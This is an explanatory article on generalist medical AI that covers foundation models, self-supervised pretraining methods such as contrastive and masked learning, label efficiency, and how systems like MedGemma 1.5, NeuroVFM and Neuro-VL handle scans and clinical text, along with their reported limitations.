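# Generalist medical AI: clinical systems built on foundation models that do many tasks with little labelled data

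## What generalist medical AI is

Generalist medical AI (GMAI) is the idea of using one large model for many clinical tasks, including tasks its developers didn't plan for. Most medical AI programs do one task, such as reporting whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A radiologist reading the same X-ray also describes the heart and lungs, notes what is normal, compares the image with earlier ones, and explains findings to colleagues. GMAI is an attempt to build software that can do all of this, as well as very different tasks on request.

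The yes-or-no program is a *specialist model*, which developers train and test for one clinical task or a few fixed ones. To build it they need *labelled data*, here a large set of X-rays that experts have marked "pneumonia present" or "pneumonia absent". Because the labels cover only pneumonia, the program cannot answer a question about a collapsed lung. Adding that ability often means collecting new labels and training again from scratch, according to *Super-Generalist* (2026). For software that outlines organs or tumours in a scan, experts may have to mark the images voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel).

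Specialist models have the advantage of being easy to measure. Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. A model built to detect pneumonia flags 90 of those 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that it catches, is 90%. It clears 855 of the 900 patients without pneumonia, so its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease that it clears, is 95%. The other 45 are false alarms, so 90 of its 135 flags, or two in three, are correct.

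In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 18 cases and raises 49 false alarms, so only about one flag in four is right. A doctor who took "95% specificity" to mean that 95% of alarms are real would be badly wrong there.

Programs like this usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as a flag. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The *area under the curve* (AUC) describes performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

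### The 2023 proposal

Moor, Banerjee and colleagues proposed GMAI in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, a perspective article published in *Nature* in April 2023. Its senior authors were Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. The article sets out a programme and does not present a working model. Moor and colleagues complained that the US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks.

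Generalist medical AI is built on *foundation models*, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then reuse for many tasks. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was an early example. Such models depend on *self-supervised learning*, in which the training targets come from the data themselves. For example, a model can be trained to predict a hidden word in a sentence. The hidden word is the correct answer, so no expert has to label anything. This kind of training can use the huge stores of unlabelled scans, reports and notes that hospitals hold.

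Moor and colleagues define GMAI as an advanced class of medical foundation models with three capabilities that conventional medical AI lacks.

Users describe a task in plain language at the time of use, and the model does it without retraining. For example, a user could ask it to measure the thickness of the gallbladder wall from an ultrasound image. Doing a task from a description alone is called *zero-shot*. CheXzero, an early medical foundation model, can detect dozens of diseases in chest X-rays without having been trained on explicit labels for them. For something new, such as an emerging virus, a doctor could put the histories of ten earlier patients with the infection into the prompt and ask how likely it is that the current patient has it too. This is *in-context learning*, and it leaves the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) unchanged. *Fine-tuning* changes the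 parameters by training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for the task.

**Flexible mixtures of data.** A *modality* is a kind of data, such as images, laboratory values or free text. Earlier multimodal models need the same fixed set of modalities every time. A GMAI model would accept whatever data the doctor has available and reply in whatever form suits, such as text plus an outline drawn on the scan. The software splits every kind of data into *tokens*, small units such as a word or a patch of an image, and feeds them together into a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformer computes how much each token should draw on the others, so a word in the doctor's question can affect how it processes one corner of an X-ray.

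**Represented medical knowledge.** A conventional model learns a statistical link between features of an image and a label, and nothing about physiology. Moor and colleagues wanted models that "formally represent" medical knowledge, for instance through knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts about things such as diseases and drugs), and that retrieve relevant articles or past cases. This is the loosest of the three definitions. In their example, a warning that a patient will probably develop acute respiratory distress syndrome includes the reasons, which are a recent chest injury and blood oxygen that keeps falling although the patient is breathing more oxygen.

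No model had all three capabilities in 2023. The language models that showed some medical reasoning could not take images and were not reliably factual, as Moor and colleagues acknowledged. They nonetheless proposed six uses:

- **Radiology reports.** The model drafts a full report, normal findings included, and links each phrase to the part of the image that supports it.
- **Surgery and other procedures.** The model annotates live video, answers spoken questions and raises an alert when the team skips a step.
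- **Bedside decision support.** The model warns that a patient is deteriorating, gives reasons and suggests next steps.
- **Note-taking.** The model drafts notes and discharge reports from the conversation and the record, and the clinician edits and approves them.
- **Chatbots for patients.** The model gives advice based on described symptoms, glucose readings, medication logs and similar data.
- **Text-to-protein generation.** The model designs protein sequences from a written description, which is laboratory research and not a clinical task.

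In Stanford University's *The promise – and pitfalls – of medical AI headed our way*, Moor predicted devices that do "maybe a thousand tasks", some of which nobody anticipated during development. The *Nature* article also warned that such models would be hard to validate and check, and that they could spread bias or expose patient data. Its most ambitious claim, which is part of its definition of "generalist", is that the new models would be widely used across medicine, "largely replacing task-specific models".

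### Three kinds of system

Attempts to build generalist medical AI followed quickly. By December 2023, *2023 Year in Review* (Rajpurkar, 2023) listed RadFM for radiology, PathChat for pathology and Google's Med-PaLM M, among others. The word "generalist" now covers at least three kinds of system, which differ in where their medical ability comes from.

#### General-purpose frontier models

These are the most capable commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Companies train them on internet-scale data for general use, including by doctors. They come closest to the first capability because they are built to take on arbitrary tasks from a plain description. They also have extensive medical knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, according to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). They accept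 images as well as text, but their training included little of the private imaging and records that hospitals hold. Companies may also change these models without notice, which affects hospitals that rely on them and, according to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), makes studies harder to reproduce.

Whether products built for doctors do better is bitterly disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and the general-purpose models did better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they did better again in the June 2026 version of the study, which used newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Peer reviewers had objected that the benchmark answers might have been in these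 models' training data, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three blinded physicians judged each response.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and contaminated benchmarks. The researchers stand by the study and their disclosures. A later preprint found the opposite, but OpenEvidence helped collect its data and paid the physicians who did the rating. Two outside researchers told Spichak that the real-question comparison was the most compelling part of the original study, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the ranking method favoured more fluent, conversational models. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

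#### Open models adapted to medicine

Some developers start from a general model whose weights (its parameters) are free to download and continue training it on medical data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, Google's MedGemma. MedGemma is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Google built it on Gemma 3, its general-purpose open model, in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

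The medical training made a large difference on images. In a zero-shot test on photographs of the retina, the small MedGemma scored 64.9%, against 14.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size and 27.7% for the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On skin conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, with 81.0% against 71.8% for the small MedGemma. MedGemma also gained more than Gemma 3 from fine-tuning, most clearly with only 10% of the available training examples, which matters for hospitals with few labelled cases.

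MedGemma partly has the first two capabilities. It can take on new tasks from a prompt, but the 4-billion-parameter version had trouble following instructions in simulated patient encounters. The original handled only two-dimensional images. MedGemma 1.5 added support for CT and MRI volumes, whole pathology slides and comparison of chest X-rays over time. It can also draw boxes around anatomical structures. It classified MRI volumes with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, though the test scans came from the same dataset as some of its training scans. It scored 69.1% on MedQA.

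Sellergren and colleagues recommend frontier models for the best broad performance. MedGemma suits users who need a model that stays fixed, runs on the hospital's own machines or costs little to operate. The advantage gained from medical training can also be short-lived. In the benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026), the medical model Baichuan-M2 had a higher average win rate than the older general model it was built from (0.552 against 0.500), but a newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored slightly higher still (0.559). Baichuan-M2 did better than Qwen3 30B-A3B on another part of the suite.

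#### Models trained inside one health system

Some hospitals have used their own archives to train models. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* defines health system learning as learning directly from the uncurated data of routine care, without a particular diagnosis as the target.

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest recent example, Neuro-VL, a model trained on brain, head and neck scans from Michigan Medicine. The archive held 961,683 CT and MRI studies, each with a radiologist's report, from about 440,000 patients. Neuro-VL answers free-text questions about a scan, writes the report and compares the scan with an earlier one. The team tested it on 31,975 questions drawn from held-out Michigan scans and 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. It scored an average of 15.9 percentage points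 higher than GPT-5.4 and beat it in 16 of 17 comparisons. When judging disease progression from two scans, Neuro-VL was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.5%.

Those margins are large, but the study has limitations. It was retrospective, and for the datasets that came with reports, GPT-5 models wrote the questions from those reports. A language model also judged the quality of the generated reports, although the team had checked its judgments against those of three clinical experts on 200 studies. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and such comparisons go out of date quickly.

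Neuro-VL accepts open-ended requests, but only about one region of the body. It takes scans and text and returns text, but it cannot fetch further patient data or consult guidelines. Other models in this group accept fewer kinds of data. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes Lang1, a model built at NYU Langone Health in New York that works only on text. It was trained on 80 billion tokens from the hospital's records and 627 billion from the internet to support operational decisions about patient flow, cost and similar matters.

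These groups overlap. Neuro-VL's language component is Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model, GPT-5 models wrote its training questions and answers, and the Michigan team has released the weights. Systems in all three groups differ from the 2023 wording on medical knowledge. GPT, MedGemma and Neuro-VL all hold their medical knowledge implicitly in their parameters, where nobody can read it as a list of facts. Developers can add retrieval, which Moor and colleagues also had in mind, as Google did when it gave web search to Med-Gemini, its medical version of Gemini.

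### Have generalists replaced specialists?

So far they have not, and even in the 2023 article, Moor and colleagues expected developers to build small, cheap specialist models on top of the numeric representations that a GMAI model produces internally.

Sellergren and colleagues report that the best specialised image models for pathology still beat theirs on several benchmarks. In lung disease, *How artificial intelligence could improve the diagnosis and management of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* cites early evidence that generalist models do not always outperform specialised ones at diagnosis or risk prediction. Neuro-VL is evidence for generalist models, since it beat NeuroVFM, the leading model specialised in brain imaging, in all 17 comparisons. But Neuro-VL only covers neuroimaging, so this result is weak evidence about how a single model for all of medicine would perform.

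Much of the recent work combines generalist and specialist models. *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist-Specialist Collaboration* (2026), co-authored by Rajpurkar, starts from the premise that generalist models adapt better and specialist models are more precise. In its design, lightweight specialist models pass their predictions, along with similar past cases, to a generalist model as context. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest using models for each organ or specialty to interpret the images, and a broader system to combine their findings with the patient's other tests and records.

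## Learning from medical data without expert labels

The part of a generalist medical AI system that interprets images usually learns in two stages. Developers first *pretrain* it on a large collection of unlabelled data, then adapt it to a specific task using a much smaller set of labelled cases, or sometimes none. Pretraining is self-supervised, and with medical data the main training tasks are matching an image with its report, working on altered or partly hidden images, and predicting the next event in a patient's record.

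### Matching images with their reports

Radiologists write a report on most scans they read, so hospital archives hold millions of images paired with descriptions. *Contrastive learning* trains a model to match each image with its report.

The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Training moves the embedding of an X-ray towards that of its report and away from those of other patients' reports. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

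Suppose the model sees one image and n reports. Let s₁ be the image's similarity to its own report and s₂ to sₙ its similarities to the others. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −ln( exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)] )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the correct report. The *temperature*, τ, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability.

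For example, a model might compare an X-ray showing pneumonia with three reports. The similarity is 0.8 for the patient's own report, 0.3 for a report of a broken rib and 0.1 for a report of a normal chest. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 8, 3 and 1, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 2.7. The right report therefore gets a probability of 2,981/3,004, or about 0.99, and the loss is 0.008. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the right report a probability of just 0.48. A model that had learned nothing and found all three reports equally similar would give each a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. The full method also does the same calculation in the other direction, matching each report to the right image.

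The trained model can label a new X-ray without further training. The user encodes the X-ray and two phrases, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and compares the image's similarity to each phrase. If the similarities are 0.35 and 0.30, the same formula with a temperature of 0.1 gives pneumonia a probability of 0.62. The user compares each disease only with its own negation because a patient can have several diseases at once. If "pneumonia" were compared with "collapsed lung", the two probabilities would sum to 1, so at most one could be above 0.5, even in a patient with both.

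Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, used this procedure to build CheXzero. They took CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, and trained it further on MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 examinations. For the text, they used the "impression", the radiologist's short summary of the findings.

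On 500 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero had an average AUC of 0.889 across five conditions, compared with 0.931 for the best model trained on expert labels. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of three radiologists on the same images. The results were more mixed on 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, where the AUC was at least 0.9 for 6 of 57 findings, at least 0.7 for 38, and below 0.7 for the other 19. CheXzero did need some labels, because Tiu and colleagues used labelled X-rays to pick the ten best versions of the model, whose outputs they averaged, and to choose the cut-off for each disease.

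### Hiding parts of an image and comparing views

Other methods use images alone. In *masked reconstruction*, the software cuts an image into patches, hides most of them and trains a network to fill in the gaps. The loss measures the difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. To fill in a missing stretch of blood vessel well, the network must learn how vessels usually run.

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) trained RETFound to reconstruct retinal images with 75% of each image hidden. They trained one version on 904,170 colour photographs of the back of the eye and another on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Both had first learned to reconstruct about 1.4 million ordinary photographs. Most of the retinal images came from 37,401 patients with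 diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

After fine-tuning, RETFound graded diabetic damage to the retina with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94 on three public datasets, and it outperformed a model pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs on all three. It could also use an eye photograph to predict, to some extent, illness elsewhere in the body within three years, with an AUC of 0.79 for heart failure and 0.67 for Parkinson's disease.

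The other image-only approach is to make several altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it, blurring it or shifting its colours, and train the network to give them similar embeddings. With only this objective, the network could give every image the same embedding. SimCLR prevents this with the contrastive loss above, using a second copy of the image in place of the report. Other methods train a student network to match a teacher network, which is a slowly updated average of past versions of the student.

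*Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (Zhou, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes one model trained across more than ten specialties using a student network and a teacher network. The 3.3 million training images included chest X-rays, CT slices, ultrasound frames, pathology patches, skin photographs and two kinds of eye image. Each image yields twelve views, two large and ten small. The software compares every view with a memory of 65,536 embeddings from earlier images, and the student learns to match the teacher's pattern of similarities. The memory keeps the model from losing what it learned about one kind of image while it trains on another. The team also balanced the mix of image types in each batch so that chest X-rays and other plentiful images would not dominate.

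It isn't clear which image-only method is best. For RETFound, masked reconstruction beat four view-matching methods on most tasks, although Zhou, Chia and colleagues caution that the networks and settings also differed. *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (2025) reports that SimCLR, a view-matching method, beat masked reconstruction on brain MRI after training on 44,958 scans from 18,759 patients.

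### Predicting the next event in a patient record

Developers can train a model on patient histories much as they train a language model on sentences. They turn each diagnosis, prescription or test result into a token and put the tokens in chronological order. Given the tokens up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

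Suppose a record contains type 2 diabetes, then high blood pressure, then a heart attack. If a model gives the heart attack a probability of 0.05, its loss on that prediction is 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6. A record with 100 events provides 99 such predictions to train on. Language models that learn from hospital notes, such as NYU Langone's Lang1, work the same way, with words in place of medical events.

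Delphi-2M is a prominent example of a model that learns from diagnoses. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that simulate how patients change, reports that Delphi-2M's developers trained it on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database. Delphi-2M estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history. It can also simulate up to 20 years of further medical events by drawing them one after another. The developers tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

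Such forecasts could support the bedside warnings that Moor and colleagues proposed, but they don't tell a doctor which treatment to choose. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, the model will learn that deaths often follow the drug, even if the drug helps. Fan and colleagues insist on separating prediction over time from comparison of treatments. They found that most studies of medical simulation models were retrospective, limited to one task or not yet clinical.

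### Routine scans from one health system

*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, is the most thorough comparison of these methods on hospital data. It introduced NeuroVFM, the brain-imaging model that Neuro-VL later beat. The Michigan team gathered 566,915 CT and MRI studies of the head and neck (5.24 million three-dimensional volumes) from over two decades of routine care. They removed corrupted files and non-image objects but did not select for particular patients or diseases.

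In NeuroVFM's training, a student network receives a small part of a scan and a teacher network receives all of it. Using a small extra network, the student must predict the teacher's embeddings of the region it did not receive. The loss is the distance between the predicted embeddings and the teacher's. Because the student never has to reproduce exact pixels, training puts less weight on image noise. The software also ignores the empty background around the head, where predictions would be easy but useless. A full training run took under 1,000 GPU hours, which a university can afford.

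The team then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise 156 diagnoses. They tested it on 21,054 CT and 29,239 MRI studies from the year after the training scans ended. The average AUC was 0.927 on CT and 0.925 on MRI.

Several of the rival models had learned from the same Michigan archive, so comparing them with NeuroVFM comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. The differences were small. NeuroVFM's AUC was 0.010 higher than that of HLIP, which learned by matching scans with their reports, and 0.016 higher than that of an otherwise identical network that learned by reconstructing hidden voxels. It was 0.022 higher than that of DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion ordinary images without labels. The amount of data mattered more. Using the whole training archive instead of 5% of it raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.10, with no sign of the gains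 levelling off.

To produce reports, the team connected NeuroVFM to an open language model, Qwen3-14B. In a blinded review, about 10% of its reports had errors in key findings, compared with 20% for GPT-5. The reviewers were study co-authors. The team also ran both systems on all 1,155 head and neck scans at Michigan during one week in January 2026, without affecting anyone's care. A language model screened the generated reports for critical findings, and clinicians judged the ones it flagged. The NeuroVFM system missed 21 of 155 patients with a critical finding, and GPT-5 missed almost four times as many. NeuroVFM's miss rate of about one in seven is still too high for a tool that works without a radiologist.

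*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) also supports pretraining on unlabelled scans. It describes the FOMO25 challenge, whose organisers released 60,529 unlabelled brain scans for pretraining and tested models from 18 teams on clinical data from outside the training set. Pretrained models did better on these data than models trained only on labelled scans, and the best of them also did better than specialist models trained on data from the test setting itself.

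*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) presents Neuro-JEPA, which also predicts embeddings of hidden regions. Its developers trained it on 1.55 million MRI sequences, less than a third of NeuroVFM's total, and it beat NeuroVFM by a large margin across three health systems and twelve public cohorts. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the amount of data. But NeuroVFM's total includes 1.6 million CT volumes, so the MRI comparison is closer to 3.6 million against 1.55 million.

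Reports remain a strong source of training data, however. Neuro-VL, whose image encoder learned by matching scans with reports, answered closed-ended questions about scans correctly 23 percentage points more often than NeuroVFM, according to Zhao and colleagues. Much of the gap may exist because Neuro-VL also trained on 740,000 written question-and-answer examples, while the Michigan team taught NeuroVFM's language model to respond to a single fixed request for key findings.

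### How many labels pretraining saves

A *label-efficiency curve* plots a model's performance against the number of labelled cases it trained on. The table gives points on this curve for MoCo-CXR, an earlier chest X-ray model that learned first from altered views of images and then from labels. The figures come from Tiu and colleagues, who compared MoCo-CXR with CheXzero on the Stanford test images.

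| Labelled X-rays used (share of dataset) | AUC, fluid around the lungs | AUC, average of five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-CXR, about 220 (0.1%) | 0.813 | not given |
| MoCo-CXR, about 2,200 (1%) | 0.885 | 0.802 |
| MoCo-CXR, about 22,000 (10%) | 0.920 | 0.850 |
| MoCo-CXR, about 224,000 (100%) | 0.953 | 0.884 |
| CheXzero, none | 0.932 | 0.889 |

CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with their reports rather than from expert labels, detected fluid around the lungs better than a rival model trained on about 22,000 labelled X-rays, but worse than the same rival trained on ten times as many. The first tenfold increase in labels raised MoCo-CXR's AUC by 0.072, and each of the next two tenfold increases raised it by about 0.035.

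NeuroVFM showed a similar pattern of diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in labelled scans showing a disease improving performance by roughly the same amount. To match its rivals, NeuroVFM needed 32% to 56% fewer such scans for CT and 7% to 38% fewer for MRI. Where a rival needed 1,000 CT scans showing a given disease, NeuroVFM would need about 440 to 680. This reduction is useful, but a hospital may not have even 440 cases of a rare disease.

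The reduction in labels varies widely with the task. For predicting heart failure, RETFound with 10% of the labelled training data outperformed the other pretraining strategies. On two datasets of diabetic eye disease, it needed 45% to 50% of the data to match them. One of the largest reported reductions comes from REMEDIS, a 2022 Google project that trained on labelled photographs and then on unlabelled medical images. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* reports that REMEDIS needed 93% fewer labels than a fully supervised approach when its developers adapted it to eye images from a different device and population.

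The size of the benefit also depends on what the comparison model was trained on. Almost any pretraining is much better than none. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026) found in *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models* that pretraining on ordinary images raised accuracy on four retinal tasks by 5 to 18 percentage points. Models with 27 to 29 million parameters matched or outperformed larger ones on three of the four tasks.

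The benefit of training on medical images depends on the task. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) compared RETFound, which was trained on retinal images, with DINOv2, which learned from ordinary images without labels. The largest DINOv2 model detected eye diseases better and with fewer labels. RETFound was better at predicting disease elsewhere in the body, where the relevant changes in the retina are subtle.

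MerMED-FM's results also suggest a small advantage. Its average AUC was 0.935 across its tests, against 0.933 for DINO, another general-purpose model. Against specialists it did well on some tasks. It detected pneumonia on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.890, where the chest model Rad-DINO reached 0.793. It was slightly worse than the skin specialist PanDerm, and on chest X-rays from Singapore hospitals it only tied with Rad-DINO. With half the fine-tuning data its average AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.948 with all of it. (The second figure does not match the paper's overall average of 0.935.)

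The strongest argument for MerMED-FM is therefore convenience, because a hospital could maintain one image model instead of seven. It still needs fine-tuning for each task and handles only two-dimensional images. Zhou, Quek and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been tested on combining several kinds of image from the same patient.

### What the data leave out, and what they add

Reports contain only what a radiologist noticed and chose to write down. Tiu and colleagues warn that CheXzero will probably miss a disease that its training reports never mention. The model may also fail when a user asks about "atelectasis" if the reports describe partly collapsed lung tissue without using that word. The contrastive loss is also flawed, because two patients with normal chests have almost the same report, yet the loss treats each one's report as a wrong answer for the other.

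Tests of NeuroVFM suggest how learning from reports can limit a model. Scan reports often don't contain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The Michigan team trained classifiers to detect the disease in one research cohort and applied them unchanged to two others. The classifier built on NeuroVFM reached AUCs of 0.935 and 0.881, compared with 0.762 and 0.691 for the one built on HLIP, which had learned from reports. HLIP did better than NeuroVFM on most tasks in a small set of head CT scans whose labels closely follow the wording of reports.

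NeuroVFM's main test still depends on radiologists' reports. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the 156 diagnoses from them, and experts checked a sample against the report text. If a radiologist missed a small bleed that NeuroVFM found, the test would count the finding as NeuroVFM's mistake.

Models can also learn a *shortcut*, a feature that often appears with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose one hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in a dataset, and its X-ray machine prints a distinctive mark in the corner of each image. A model can score well by recognising the mark, but it will fail at a hospital whose machine prints no mark. Pretraining doesn't remove this risk. A network that learns to fill in missing patches learns how a scanner's images look along with the anatomy, and fine-tuning can then link that appearance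 to a disease.

Contrastive learning can fail in the same way. If a batch mixes CT and MRI, a model can rule out half the reports just by recognising the type of scan. The Michigan team therefore trained HLIP by comparing CT scans only with CT reports and MRI scans only with MRI reports.

RETFound shows how much performance can fall in a new setting. When Zhou, Chia and colleagues tested it on UK Biobank, its AUC for predicting stroke from eye photographs fell from 0.754 to about 0.59. The cameras and the patients' ages and ethnicities differed from those at Moorfields, and the results don't show how much of the fall came from the cameras and how much from the patients.

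The same team found that age could act as a shortcut in predicting heart attacks. They compared patients who went on to have a heart attack with a control group that was 5.3 years younger on average. A simple formula using only age reached an AUC of 0.63, better than both models pretrained on ordinary photographs. RETFound's performance held steady when the team chose controls closer in age to the patients, so its predictions relied on more than age.

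NeuroVFM stayed accurate across scanner manufacturers, magnetic field strengths and medical centres. But the main test scans came from the same Michigan health system as the training scans, and about a third of the test patients also had scans in the training set. Removing those patients barely changed the results, though the model could still have relied on features unrelated to disease that all Michigan scans share. The Alzheimer's results on outside cohorts are therefore better evidence that NeuroVFM learned about disease.

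## Combining images, records and medical knowledge in one model

The training methods above mostly produce image encoders. To build a system that can answer a doctor's question about a scan, developers usually connect an encoder to a language model, as in MedGemma 1.5 and Neuro-VL.

### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, types "white cell count 14.2, temperature 38.6" and asks whether there is fluid around the lungs. Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, describe the usual design as an encoder, a connector and a decoder. The question passes through it in five steps:

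1. The software cuts the X-ray into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder is itself a transformer, so each vector also reflects the rest of the image.
3. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In CXR-LLaVA, a chest X-ray model, it turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096. (The match with the pixel and patch counts is a coincidence.)
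4. The software splits the typed text into tokens, looks up a vector for each one and puts them in the same sequence as the image vectors.
5. The language model, which is the decoder, computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence and repeats. After "small left pleural", the likeliest next word is "effusion", the medical term for fluid around the lung.

A white cell count of 14.2 enters the model as a few tokens of text. Nothing in the design marks that value as high, so to recognise that, the model must have learned from its training text that the normal range ends at about 11.

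The connecting layer is small, and developers can train it separately. Razzaq and colleagues describe how the developers of LLaVA-Med, an early medical vision-language model, first froze the encoder and language model and trained only the connecting layer to link image features with medical terms. They then trained the connecting layer and language model together on conversations GPT-4 had written about medical images. The whole process took less than 15 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

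### Why a CT scan doesn't fit

A CT scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels and divided into 1,024 patches, has about 307,000 patches in total. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. Treating each patch as a token would take about 200 times as many comparisons as using 21,760, the most image tokens Google allowed per CT or MRI study in MedGemma 1.5.

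The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* explains how Google stayed under that limit. The software rescales each slice to 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into 4,096 patches. The software then averages the patch vectors in blocks of 16, leaving 256 tokens per slice. If a study has more than 85 slices, the software keeps 85 evenly spaced ones, so the slices take up at most 21,760 tokens.

Dropping slices can remove a small finding from the scan. With 85 slices out of 300, the software keeps one in every three or four. If the slices are 1 millimetre apart, a 3-millimetre lung nodule appears on three of them, and the model has roughly a one-in-six chance of receiving none of the three. A 5-millimetre nodule will always appear on at least one of the slices kept. The limit covers the whole study, so an MRI examination with four long sequences gets only about 21 slices for each.

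Averaging can also obscure small findings. A chest X-ray is about 43 centimetres across, so each of its 256 tokens covers a square 2.7 centimetres wide. A 5-millimetre nodule fills less than 3% of that area. The nodule can still affect the answer, because the encoder extracts features such as edges and textures before the averaging, but only if the encoder has learned to detect the features of such nodules. Google froze the image encoder while training MedGemma 1.5, so the new CT and MRI data changed only the language model. Further training of the language model can't recover details that the encoder discards.

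Brightness is compressed too. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air about −1,000, but the encoder accepts only 256 levels in each of three colour channels. MedGemma 1.5 uses the red channel for the whole range from −1,024 to 1,024, green for soft tissue (−135 to 215) and blue for the brain (0 to 80). If fresh blood measures 65 units and the surrounding brain tissue 35, they are about 4 levels apart in the red channel, which is easy to miss, but 96 levels apart in the blue channel.

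Pathology slides are larger still. At 20× magnification, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square fills about 1,100 patches of 896 by 896 pixels. MedGemma 1.5 accepts at most 126 patches per slide, drawn at random, so it would receive about one in nine and could miss a small cluster of cancer cells. At 5×, the whole piece fits in about 70 patches, but with a quarter of the resolution in each direction.

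MedGemma 1.5 scored only 61.1% on CT and 64.7% on MRI when Google tested it on yes-or-no questions about conditions such as bleeding in the head, lung nodules and torn knee cartilage. Guessing would score 50%, because the test had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Lost image detail is one plausible reason for the low scores. Another is faulty labels, since Google extracted them from reports and counted a condition as absent if the report didn't mention it.

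### When some of the data are missing

Developers of earlier multimodal models had to substitute something, such as an average value, for a missing scan or test. A vision-language model needs no substitute for a missing scan, because its input sequence is simply shorter.

The model will answer even when a crucial test is missing, and its training data can teach it to make up the missing information. Radiologists often write that a finding is "worse than last week", so a model trained on their reports but given only the current image learns to write comparisons with scans it never received. For pretraining, Google removed mentions of change over time from the chest X-ray reports. It tested comparison separately by giving MedGemma 1.5 two X-rays and asking whether a condition had improved, stayed stable or worsened. The model scored 65.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

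This design doesn't need a dataset in which every patient has every kind of data, which few hospitals can supply. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, 282,963 CT studies and 167,674 MRI studies from American outpatient centres, and 335,825 pathology slides, among other sources. Each image came with text, and the model's task was always to produce text, so one language model could learn from all of them. Google also trained separate teacher models on CT, MRI and pathology, and trained MedGemma to match their predicted probabilities for each word.

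The weakness of this approach is that it rarely trains the model to combine evidence. A cancer specialist might consider a CT scan, a biopsy slide and blood tests together, but Google's tests on scans and slides each use only one kind of image, sometimes with a short patient history.

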